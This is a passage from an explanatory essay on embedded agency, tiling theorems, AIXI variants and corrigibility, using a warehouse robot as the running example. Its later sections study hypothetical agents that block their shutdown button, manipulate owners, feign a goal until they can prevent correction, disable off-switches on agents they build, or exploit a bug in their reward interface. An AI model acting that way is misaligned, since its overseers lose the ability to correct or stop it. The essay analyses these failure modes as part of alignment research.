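Their main theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decisions. Suppose the robot passes its cabinet on the way to a shelf. At the cabinet, it can drive on or install a patch that will force it to grip when it reaches the shelf. It could also pretend to install the patch, which takes just as long as installing it and means sorting one fewer box. The table shows how many boxes it would sort.

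| At the cabinet | Grips at the shelf | Releases at the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 9 | 3 |
| Pretends to install the patch | 8 | 2 |

The proof compares the patch with the best alternative in five steps. Here a is an action at the cabinet that doesn't modify the robot, a′ is an action at the shelf, and 𝔼[u | …] is the utility the robot expects if it takes the actions listed:

$$\begin{aligned}
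\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{install}] &= \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{pretend, grip}]\\
&\le \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a,\, a']\\
&\le \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid a,\ \text{shelf action from the best pair}]\\
&= \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid a,\ \text{shelf action from the robot's usual rule}]\\
&= \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is a fairness assumption that installing the patch is worth the same as pretending to install it and then gripping anyway, which is 8 boxes. The second line needs no assumption, since the best pair of actions can't be worse than this one. The best pair is to drive on and grip, which is worth 9 boxes.

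The third line uses an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which says that the robot expects at least 9 boxes if it takes the shelf action from the best pair, even if it has not yet worked out which action that is. In the fourth line, the robot expects its usual rule to pick the same shelf action, which excludes cases like the red and green buttons. The last line holds because the robot knows that it follows its usual rule. Installing the patch is therefore no better than the best action that leaves the robot's program unchanged.

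This result satisfies the Vingean principle more fully, because the robot knows only how it will decide at the shelf, not what it will do. But Demski and colleagues consider the assumption in the third line very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Without that assumption, the robot in the example can make a worse choice. Suppose it knows that it will take the best shelf action but hasn't worked out which one that is, and considers both equally likely. It then expects (9 + 3)/2 = 6 boxes from driving on and 8 from the patch, so it installs the patch. It would have got 9 boxes by driving on, so it loses one box because it couldn't predict how good its own choice would be.

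Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as mathematical sketches, and the model leaves out much of what makes an agent embedded. Each modification changes the action for exactly one observation, always works, and can't lead to further modifications. The model excludes changes such as a falling box jolting a memory card loose. Fairness also excludes speed, the most common reason for an upgrade. A program that made the same choices in half the time would produce the same policy, so by assumption it would be worth no more than the old one.

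The theorems also guarantee something weaker than reflective stability and closer to reflective consistency. They show that the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself, but it might still accept a successor with a different design and equal expected utility.

The results are general in that they don't depend on a particular utility function or environment. But the agent needs a probability distribution that can describe its own expectations, and no computer with limited resources could maintain one as accurately as the proof requires. Demski and colleagues hope to replace this distribution with a form of logical induction. Logical induction creates a problem for updateless agents because they act on commitments they would have made from their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary.

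Another problem is that a UDT agent needs probabilities for its own possible states of belief, and a full description of such a state is much longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor has assigned a probability so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, together with some further conditions, would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

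### Learning the value of future choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption that the agent knows how good its future choices will be. The manuscript names no author, and it dates from September 2025 or later because it cites another manuscript from that month. Its more elaborate proofs deserve caution until someone has checked them and vouched for them by name.

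Its first step is easy to verify. If the robot underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, that error does not grow through the rest of the chain, so no modification can look better by more than ε. The doubtful robot fits this bound, since it undervalued its choice by 3 boxes and preferred the patch by 2.

In the manuscript's next setting, the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results. Under further conditions, its average error and its average preference for modifying itself both shrink towards zero. In one version of this result, learning about the choice at the cabinet must reveal nothing about the choice at the shelf. Another version drops this condition and instead requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The agent can learn what a patch is worth without installing it, by acting as if it were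 installed and counting the boxes.

This keeps the Vingean principle and requires much less self-knowledge, so it suits a limited agent better than the original theorem. But an average can hide rare errors. Suppose the robot badly misjudges itself in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 such errors, a rate of 1%, and the rate will keep falling. But if the robot permanently rewrites itself in any one of those rounds, it could still remove its own goal.

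Exploration creates another difficulty for an embedded agent. The version that relies on exploration assumes that the average reward for each combination of actions stays the same from round to round, however often the agent has tried it. The loose shelf above the robot's cabinet violates that assumption, because a robot that keeps taking boxes from it will eventually be unable to continue to another round.

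## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts what it will perceive, but it treats its own actions as free choices that its hypotheses don't have to explain. Several designs try to embed AIXI in its world by removing this exception, so that the agent predicts its own behaviour or can at least consider worlds that contain agents like itself. To solve Larsen's problem, such a design would have to be able to run on a computer, represent changes to its own program, and keep its goal through those changes.

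### Joint AIXI

The most direct approach is to use one predictor for the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output its percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses output everything: an action, a percept, another action, and so on. To predict what an action would lead to, the agent adds the action to its history and weighs the hypotheses again:

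$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\, \nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

Here h is the history so far, a is the action and e is the next percept. Each νᵢ is a hypothesis with starting weight wᵢ, and ξ (xi) is their weighted mixture. The second equation treats an action as evidence, like an observation. If the warehouse robot grips, the hypotheses that gave gripping a high probability gain weight.

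Wyeth and Hutter tested this predictor on what they call the simplest possible environment. The agent has two actions, and each percept copies the action it has just taken. In the warehouse, the percept could be a lamp that lights when the robot grips and stays dark when it releases. A person would learn this rule in a few trials, but Wyeth and Hutter adapted an older theorem about sequence prediction to show that joint AIXI's predictor never learns it reliably on some infinite sequences of actions. However long such a sequence has run, the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct percept will later drop below some fixed number less than 1.

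Suppose that number is 0.6. The predictor's score for the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to each correct signal. After fourteen lapses, the score is at most 0.6^14, or about 0.0008, and it keeps falling towards zero. AIXI's own predictor can't do this badly. If it initially gives the copying rule a weight of 0.001, its score never falls below 0.001, whatever the actions are.

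Normalizing the predictor's probabilities removes this particular failure. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for "lit" and "dark" can add up to less than 1. Normalization divides each probability by their sum. If the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct signal and 0.006 to the wrong one, the remaining 0.394 is the probability that no further signal comes. After normalization, the correct signal has a probability of 0.6/0.606, or about 0.99.

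Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. This result also shows that the original predictor failed in the lamp example because it gave too much probability to the history ending. It gave very little to the wrong signal. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, such as a warehouse where the gripper sometimes slips, but the question is open.

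Another assumption behind the failure is that an adversary chooses the actions. A working joint AIXI would choose its own, and it might never produce a sequence that confuses its predictor. An ordinary program couldn't produce one, because all the confusing sequences are uncomputable. Joint AIXI might, because it chooses actions by a process more powerful than any of its hypotheses. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well or fail when it chooses its own actions.

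### Reflective oracles

An agent can avoid this mismatch if its hypotheses are as powerful as it is. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) provides the tool for this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could always answer. The oracle in this paper answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle.

Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" For a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows this rule:

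$$\begin{aligned}
P(M = 1) > p &\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the answer is yes}\\
P(M = 1) < p &\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the answer is no}\\
P(M = 1) = p &\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the answer may be random}
\end{aligned}$$

The third line makes the oracle possible. Suppose the contrary robot, which does the opposite of any forecast it reads, asks the oracle whether its probability of gripping is above one half. It releases if the answer is yes and grips if the answer is no, so either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the robot grips with probability exactly one half, and the rule permits either answer.

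Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle follows this rule for all such programs at once. The oracle gives definite answers except at the exact boundary, so an agent can narrow a program's probability to an interval of about 0.001 by asking ten questions, each halving the remaining range.

An agent with two actions needs only one question to make a decision. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

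$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the outcomes of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the long aisle is action 1 and the short aisle is action 0, with average utilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.55. The agent asks whether this is more than one half, gets the answer yes, and takes the long aisle.

If two robots in the warehouse each chose an action by running the other's program, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither would ever act. With the oracle, an agent doesn't have to simulate the warehouse, so each robot can treat the other as an ordinary part of it.

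Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents choosing this way play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two such agents would each show heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle.

They also proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the agents play. For example, two robots that meet in an aisle can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If they share an oracle that corresponds to keeping left, they will never collide, even though they never agreed on a rule, but if their oracles differ, they might. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*,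 Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents all use the same oracle. They consider it more reasonable to assume that a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

### How the oracle supplies a grain of truth

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the grain of truth problem in 1993. Suppose each of two robots keeps a list of strategies that the other might be following and works out the best response to that list. The first robot's best response may not be on the second robot's list. Adding it may change the second robot's best response to one that the first robot's list lacks. Adding that one to the first robot's list can change the first robot's best response, and so on.

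Reflective oracles end this regress. The list can contain every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies. Such a program can also work out a best response to the whole list, so that response is already on the list. Reflective AIXI combines this idea with AIXI's planning. It can consider worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, which AIXI can't do.

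An agent with a grain of truth makes predictions that converge on what happens, but it may still act badly because it explores too little. Wyeth and colleagues therefore also study agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. When these agents play any computable game, even one whose rules they don't know at the start, the probability that each agent plays within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

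This is a strong result about learning, but it compares the agent only with the best that any agent could do from the agent's current position. Suppose the warehouse robot explores the loose shelf and crushes its cabinet. It can no longer sort boxes whatever it does, so it is doing as well as possible and satisfies the theorem. A designer who wants the robot to survive needs a different guarantee.

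Reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI, unless AIXI is allowed to take slightly suboptimal actions. They regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

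They also call the main limitation of reflective AIXI serious. Reflective AIXI still assumes unbounded computation, so it isn't clear how the theory would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent improves its own program and the improved version does the same. Like Hibbard's equations, the theory gives the agent no reason to want a faster processor.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has two separate sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy, and it chooses actions by this rule:

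$$a^* = \arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(ha)$$

Here ξ is the agent's mixture of hypotheses about the environment, ζ (zeta) is its mixture of hypotheses about itself, and V is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI searches through every future action it might take, whereas Self-AIXI compares only its possible next actions and predicts the later ones, much as people make plans without knowing exactly how they will carry them out.

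A poor self-model can lead to poor choices. Suppose the warehouse robot is again choosing between the long aisle, worth 9 boxes, and a look at the short aisle from the corner, worth 9.6 on average if it then chooses well. If it expects to choose by coin toss at the corner, it counts on 10 or 8 boxes when the short aisle is clear, which has a probability of 0.8, and on 0 or 8 when it is blocked. Going there is then worth only

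$$0.8 \times \frac{10 + 8}{2} + 0.2 \times \frac{0 + 8}{2} = 8 \text{ boxes.}$$

The robot would then take the long aisle, even though it would have chosen well at the corner. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it installs an unnecessary patch because it can't predict how well it will choose later. Demski and colleagues had to exclude this mistake by assumption, but Self-AIXI can correct it by learning. Each time Self-AIXI picks the better action, ζ gives more weight to the hypothesis that the agent makes good choices, which raises the value of plans that depend on good choices later.

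Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI. Their argument requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among the hypotheses in ζ, but they didn't construct a set of hypotheses for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed one using a reflective oracle. The argument also requires a technical condition on how the agent would behave in situations that its own policy never leads to, and nobody has shown that any version of the agent meets this condition.

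### Embedded universal agents

Self-AIXI learns about itself and about the world separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) combines the two. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes both how the agent acts and how everything around it responds. Joint AIXI's predictor also works this way, but Meulemans and colleagues build sets of hypotheses that include the universe the agent is really in.

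Because each hypothesis covers both subjects, the agent's own action can teach it about its surroundings. After taking an action, it updates the weight of each universe λ (lambda) by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

The numerator is the action's probability in universe λ, and the denominator is the average of that probability over all the universes, weighted by the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot considers two universes equally likely. In one, robots of its model grip in this situation with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. When the robot grips, the first universe's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If another robot of the same model is in the next aisle, the first robot now has reason to expect that one to grip too.

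The main theorem about prediction is that, if the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. The environment can change over time, so it can contain other learning agents.

This condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the true universe includes the agent, whose choices depend on its initial weights. If a designer changes those weights to make the true universe more probable, the agent may act differently, and a different universe becomes the true one. The set of hypotheses must therefore contain the resulting universe whichever weights the designer chooses. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with reflective oracles and also with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use. They prove that this inductor exists, but the proof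 does not provide a program that could run on a real computer.

#### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The difference between these agents and ordinary planners is clearest when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' example, each player either cooperates or defects, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs to the first player are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
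|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the twin's choice as fixed. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so both twins defect and get 1 each.

An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's. It knows that the twin runs the same program, so it expects both to make the same choice. It gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theorists object that cooperating doesn't cause the twin to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues answer that each agent does better when both cooperate than when both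 defect, and that an agent that is part of its world has good reason to take its similarity to other agents into account.

Real agents would seldom be certain that they were facing a copy. In another of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play repeated rounds without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. At the start, each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a range of possible policies.

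If the other is a copy, cooperating pays 1 more than defecting. If the other is independent, defecting pays 1 more. The agent should therefore cooperate once the probability of a copy exceeds one half. Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have produced the moves so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\, m}.$$

Suppose α is 0.1 and both agents begin by defecting. Suppose also that 1% of the possible policies always defect and that half of the others drop out with each round of defection. After three rounds, m is about 0.134 and the probability of a copy is about 0.45, so both agents defect again. After four rounds, m is about 0.072 and the probability is about 0.61. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on, because each further matching move makes a copy more likely.

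But if α had been below about 0.0099, the two agents would have defected forever, because each could still have explained the matching moves well enough by supposing that the other followed one of the 1% of policies that always defect. The agents' behaviour therefore depends on the value of α they held before seeing any evidence. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Ockham's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

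A general result for repeated games is that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent did something it never does.

### Two larger departures from AIXI

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed space-time embedded intelligence, which drops the boundary between agent and world. The environment computes the agent, can alter it, and limits how much time and memory it has. In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. In this model, a box jolting a memory card loose in the robot's cabinet is an ordinary event that changes some of those bits.

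This model, which treats the agent as a collection of bits, represents changes to the agent's program better than any version of AIXI does. But it provides very little theory of what the agent is like, because it doesn't require the bits to plan, hold beliefs or have a goal. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

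Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) gives up precise probabilities and the agent's privileged point of view. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst case in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which helps an agent too small to model everything. The agent has beliefs about which computations the physical world is running, and it locates itself by finding where the world runs the agent's program.

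In this theory, a goal depends on which computations the world runs and what they output, whereas AIXI's goal depends on the agent's percepts. This restricts which goals the agent can have. In Kosoy's original version, running one more computation can never make an outcome worse, so a designer couldn't give the robot the goal of ensuring that nobody ever runs a certain program. Wyeth and Hutter place the theory among the more extreme departures from AIXI and don't analyze it.

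### What the agents expect after a rewrite

The convergence results for these designs concern predictions, rewards and equilibria. They don't establish that an agent would keep its goal if it could rewrite itself. The agents' decision rules give some indication of whether it would, because Everitt and colleagues showed that this depends heavily on which policy an agent expects to follow after a rewrite.

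Suppose again that the warehouse robot can keep its program and sort 10 boxes, or install one that makes staples and sort none. Different versions of Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat this choice differently. The version that plans over the whole future ignores its predictions of its own behaviour when planning. It searches for the best policy, given its predictions of what it will perceive, and assumes that it will carry that policy out. Unless it has learned that its actions stop having their usual effects after the rewrite, it expects to keep sorting boxes with the staple program installed. Like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, it then has no reason to refuse the staple program. AIXI, joint AIXI and reflective AIXI plan in the same way.

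The version that looks one step ahead uses its self-model to predict all its later actions, as Self-AIXI does. If the self-model correctly predicts that the robot will make staples after the rewrite, the robot expects no boxes and refuses the rewrite, like a realistic agent. Versions in between plan a fixed number of steps and use the self-model after that. A robot that plans ten steps ahead would assume that it will still choose well for nine steps after installing the staple program, and would predict staple-making only after that.

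| Design | Can a computer run it? | Does it represent changes to its program? | Would it keep its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | No | It predicts its actions but ignores those predictions when planning | No guarantee |
| Reflective AIXI | Only by guesses that settle in the limit | It can model other agents like itself, but its treatment of self-improvement is unclear | No guarantee |
| Self-AIXI | With a suitable oracle, only in the limit | Through predictions of its later actions | It would refuse a bad rewrite that it predicted correctly |
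| Embedded universal agents | No practical program | As in Self-AIXI, if they plan only a few steps ahead | The same, for versions that use the self-model |
| Space-time embedded agents | The world's limits apply to them by definition | Yes, directly | Nothing in the most extreme model requires a goal |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | No practical program | It has beliefs about where its program runs | Open |

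Self-prediction therefore looks like the most promising of these ideas for goal stability, but it depends on the robot correctly predicting the results of an action it may never have taken. A robot that never installs new programs has no experience of what happens when it does, so its beliefs about rewriting itself can stay wrong indefinitely, and the equilibrium result allows this.

The mathematics an embedded agent uses to consider such actions can make this problem worse. A robot that is certain it won't open its cabinet can't calculate what would happen if it did, because the calculation divides by the probability of opening it, which is zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every possible action some probability. They note that it is enough to include, among the universes the agent considers possible, one in which everything happens at random.

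Suppose the robot gives that random universe a weight of 0.01 and gives the other 0.99 to universes in which it never opens the cabinet. When it considers opening the cabinet, only the random universe fits that action, so that universe's weight rises to 1. The robot's estimate of what a new program would do then comes entirely from a universe where programs have no reliable effects. If the estimated value happens to be higher than that of an ordinary day's sorting, the robot will open the cabinet.

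An agent that predicts accurately could still want to replace its way of making decisions. Meulemans and colleagues' agents update on everything they perceive, so they would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that foresaw this before the coin toss would have a reason to build a successor that decides differently, though the successor could have the same goal.

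## What each trade-off means for the design of a safe agent

No known design fully combines generality, embeddedness and reflective stability. Until someone finds one, a developer who wants to build a safe agent has to accept less of at least one property. A less general agent can do fewer tasks, and reducing embeddedness restricts where the agent can operate. Giving up stability may not be the worst choice, because a stable goal is an advantage only if it is the right goal.

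### Stability preserves mistakes

Some faults in a self-improving AI system would disappear as it improved. If it lost to people at poker or crashed when it saw a picture of a dolphin, it would have a reason to fix the fault whatever its goal was. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts such faults with wanting paperclips instead of a good future for people. A paperclip maximizer could become far more intelligent and still want paperclips, because it would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result.

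He compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the murders and objects to them now. For the same reason, a paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that made it kind.

Yudkowsky calls a feature of an agent a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if it has several possible settings and an agent with any one of them would, other things being equal, choose to keep it. The utility function is the main example, but an agent's decision theory and starting probabilities can be others. For example, an agent might start with beliefs that let any stranger extort money from it by mentioning a tiny chance of an enormous reward, and it might keep those beliefs no matter how much physics it learned.

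If a robot has ten independent features, each with two settings, and would choose to keep whichever settings it has, there are 1,024 possible stable robots. The designer may want only one of them. Self-improvement won't move the robot closer to that one, so the designer has to get all ten settings right. The robot might discover what its designer wanted, but knowing this wouldn't make it want the same thing.

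Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* similarly warns that stable institutions could threaten humanity's future if their values were poorly chosen and too inflexible. A designer who doubts that a machine's goal is right therefore has a reason to want a machine that people can still change.

### Less generality: fixed policies

The simplest safe design is a narrow system with a fixed policy. An engineer could give the table-driven warehouse robot a fifth action, "stop", and use one of its 20 sensor bits to report whether someone has pressed a red button. The engineer would then write "stop" in every row where that bit is on, which is half the table, or 524,288 rows. A short program can quickly check them all.

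This robot has no reason to resist shutdown because it never considers being shut down. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when an agent is intelligent and independent enough to think of disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building other agents without buttons.

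But the engineer has checked only the table. If the wire from the button frays, the bit stays off and the robot keeps driving. Soares and colleagues want a safe agent to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and a robot that never thinks about its button can't do that unless someone foresaw the fault. The robot also can't handle other situations its designer overlooked, and a table with enough memory to cover many more of them would soon be too large to build.

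A developer who wants to avoid generality could build many narrow systems, each for one job. One might sort boxes, and another might inspect shelves for loose bolts. Together they would cover much more than any one of them, but something has to decide what to do when none of them fits. If a person decides, the work can go no faster than that person. If a program decides, it needs the generality the developer was trying to avoid, and the developer has to make sure its goals are safe. Narrow systems with fixed policies therefore suit jobs that someone can describe in advance, which excludes most research.

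### Less embeddedness: planning in a formal world

A developer can keep powerful planning but restrict it to a formal domain. A theorem prover, for example, searches for a sequence of permitted steps that leads from given axioms to a given statement. A chess program searches through legal moves in the same way.

In such a domain, the separation between agent and environment that *Embedded Agency* describes in traditional models of rational action holds. In chess, the rules determine exactly what each move leads to, and the program is not part of the board position. Its goal can also be exact, because checkmate is precisely defined. Unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so a planner that considers only chess has no reason to prevent it. The user of a theorem prover doesn't even have to trust the planner, because a much simpler program can check the finished proof line by line.

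However, the computer that runs the planner is still in the world. Soares and colleagues recount an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a local search modelled on evolution, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had included those computers in the problem, but they affected the circuit's output and therefore its score.

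Everitt and colleagues' chess agent escaped its formal domain by finding a bug in its text interface. A planner that scores moves only by the rules of chess could not find such a bug. The danger returns if a developer trains the planner by rewarding the output of a real machine, as in the chess agent's case, because the training then favours anything that raises the reward, including exploiting a fault in the program that checks proofs. The developer can reduce the risk by using a small, independently tested proof checker and never running the planner's output as a program.

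A solution in the formal domain also has to be useful outside it. The warehouse owner could give a planner a list of shelves and box weights and ask for the layout that makes sorting fastest. If the list omits a loose bolt in the shelf above the robot's cabinet, the planner may put the heaviest boxes on that shelf. People can check the list, but a planner that finds surprising layouts will also exploit omissions in ways they don't expect.

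A problem is much easier to translate into a formal statement when it is already mathematical. For example, a prover could help with tiling results, and people could check its proofs without knowing its goals. They would still have to judge whether the assumptions described a real agent.

### Less stability: goals that people can correct

The third option is to build a general agent that acts in the world and keep correcting its goal. This appeals to designers who don't expect to get the goal right the first time. But a utility maximizer usually has the same reason to resist correction as to refuse the staple program, even if it knows that people meant to give it a different goal. It might even pretend to have that goal until it is powerful enough to prevent correction.

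Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Their definition also requires the agent to preserve people's ability to correct it each time it is rewritten, and to make sure they can correct every agent it builds. The designer gives up a stable goal but still needs stable corrigibility, because people would soon be unable to correct an agent that could drop its corrigibility.

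Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the smallest version of this problem. The AI system should want to preserve an off-switch, even if it can modify itself, but should not want to cause or prevent the switch being pressed.

#### Balancing two utility functions

The obvious method gives the agent one utility function for normal work and another for shutdown. Suppose the warehouse robot expects to sort 10 boxes if nobody presses its button, and receives a fixed value for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 0.3. The robot could block the button, or annoy its owner enough to raise the chance to 0.9. Either action would take as long as sorting one box.

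| Value of shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button | Annoys the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 18.9 |

The robot behaves well only in the middle row, where shutdown is worth as much as a normal day. That balance won't last. If a lorry arrives and the robot now expects to sort 30 boxes, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, while blocking it is worth 29.

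Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction that adjusts itself, based on Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

U_N is the utility function for normal work, U_S is the one for shutdown, and a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction f compensates the agent for the work it misses and cancels whatever it expects to gain or lose from shutdown itself. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. Once someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f depends only on a and can't affect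 what the agent chooses after the press.

But the correction also compensates the agent for removing the button's effect. Suppose the robot is writing software for a forklift and can choose between a version that stops when someone presses the button and one that doesn't. The robot sorts 10 boxes with the version that stops and averages 10.1 with the other. The shutdown function gives 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the forklift keeps going.

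| Forklift | Value if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction f | Value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

The robot chooses the forklift that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent would make this choice no matter how small the gain or how large the harm. The same reasoning applies when the robot rewrites its own program, so its acceptance of shutdown is not reflectively stable.

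The correction also makes the agent act as if nobody will press the button, so it can favor actions that cause the button to be pressed when things go badly. For example, if a delivery that lets the robot sort 10 boxes arrives with probability one half, and the robot otherwise sorts none, waiting is worth 5 boxes on average. If the robot first builds an arm that presses its button whenever the delivery fails, then assuming that nobody presses the button implies that the delivery came, so the robot values building the arm at 10 boxes. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make the delivery more likely.

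Armstrong's own version avoids the forklift problem, but Soares and colleagues report that it leads agents to take bad gambles as though they had false beliefs. They also don't expect penalties for deception to work, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would look for a kind of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted a design that never gave the agent such a reason, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

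*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of harming anyone, and it would have the same reason to keep its goal as a paperclip maximizer. The drawback, shown in the bottom row of the button table, is that the agent may manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is not very serious, which is easier to accept if the agent can press the button itself than if it has to frighten someone into pressing it.

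### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In 2025, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference about when shutdown comes. Such an agent has preferences only between trajectories in which shutdown comes at the same time. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

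A robot sorts boxes, and its owner will probably switch it off at noon. Blocking the off button would take the robot as long as sorting one box and would probably let it keep working until six.

| Choice | Chance of shutdown at noon | Boxes if shut down at noon | Boxes if shut down at six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Blocks the button | 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 27 |

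An ordinary planner expects 27 boxes if it blocks the button and 12 if it doesn't, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone yields 10 boxes rather than 9 if shutdown comes at noon, and 30 rather than 29 if it comes at six, so the agent leaves it alone. It ignores that blocking the button makes a six o'clock shutdown more likely.

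The argument doesn't depend on the robot having a good goal, because the comparison has the same result if the robot makes paperclips. It does assume that resisting shutdown uses up some of the agent's resources, and Thornley expects this to be true nearly always, since resistance takes time and energy. An agent might still block its shutdown button by accident, say by building a factory on top of it, so he recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down.

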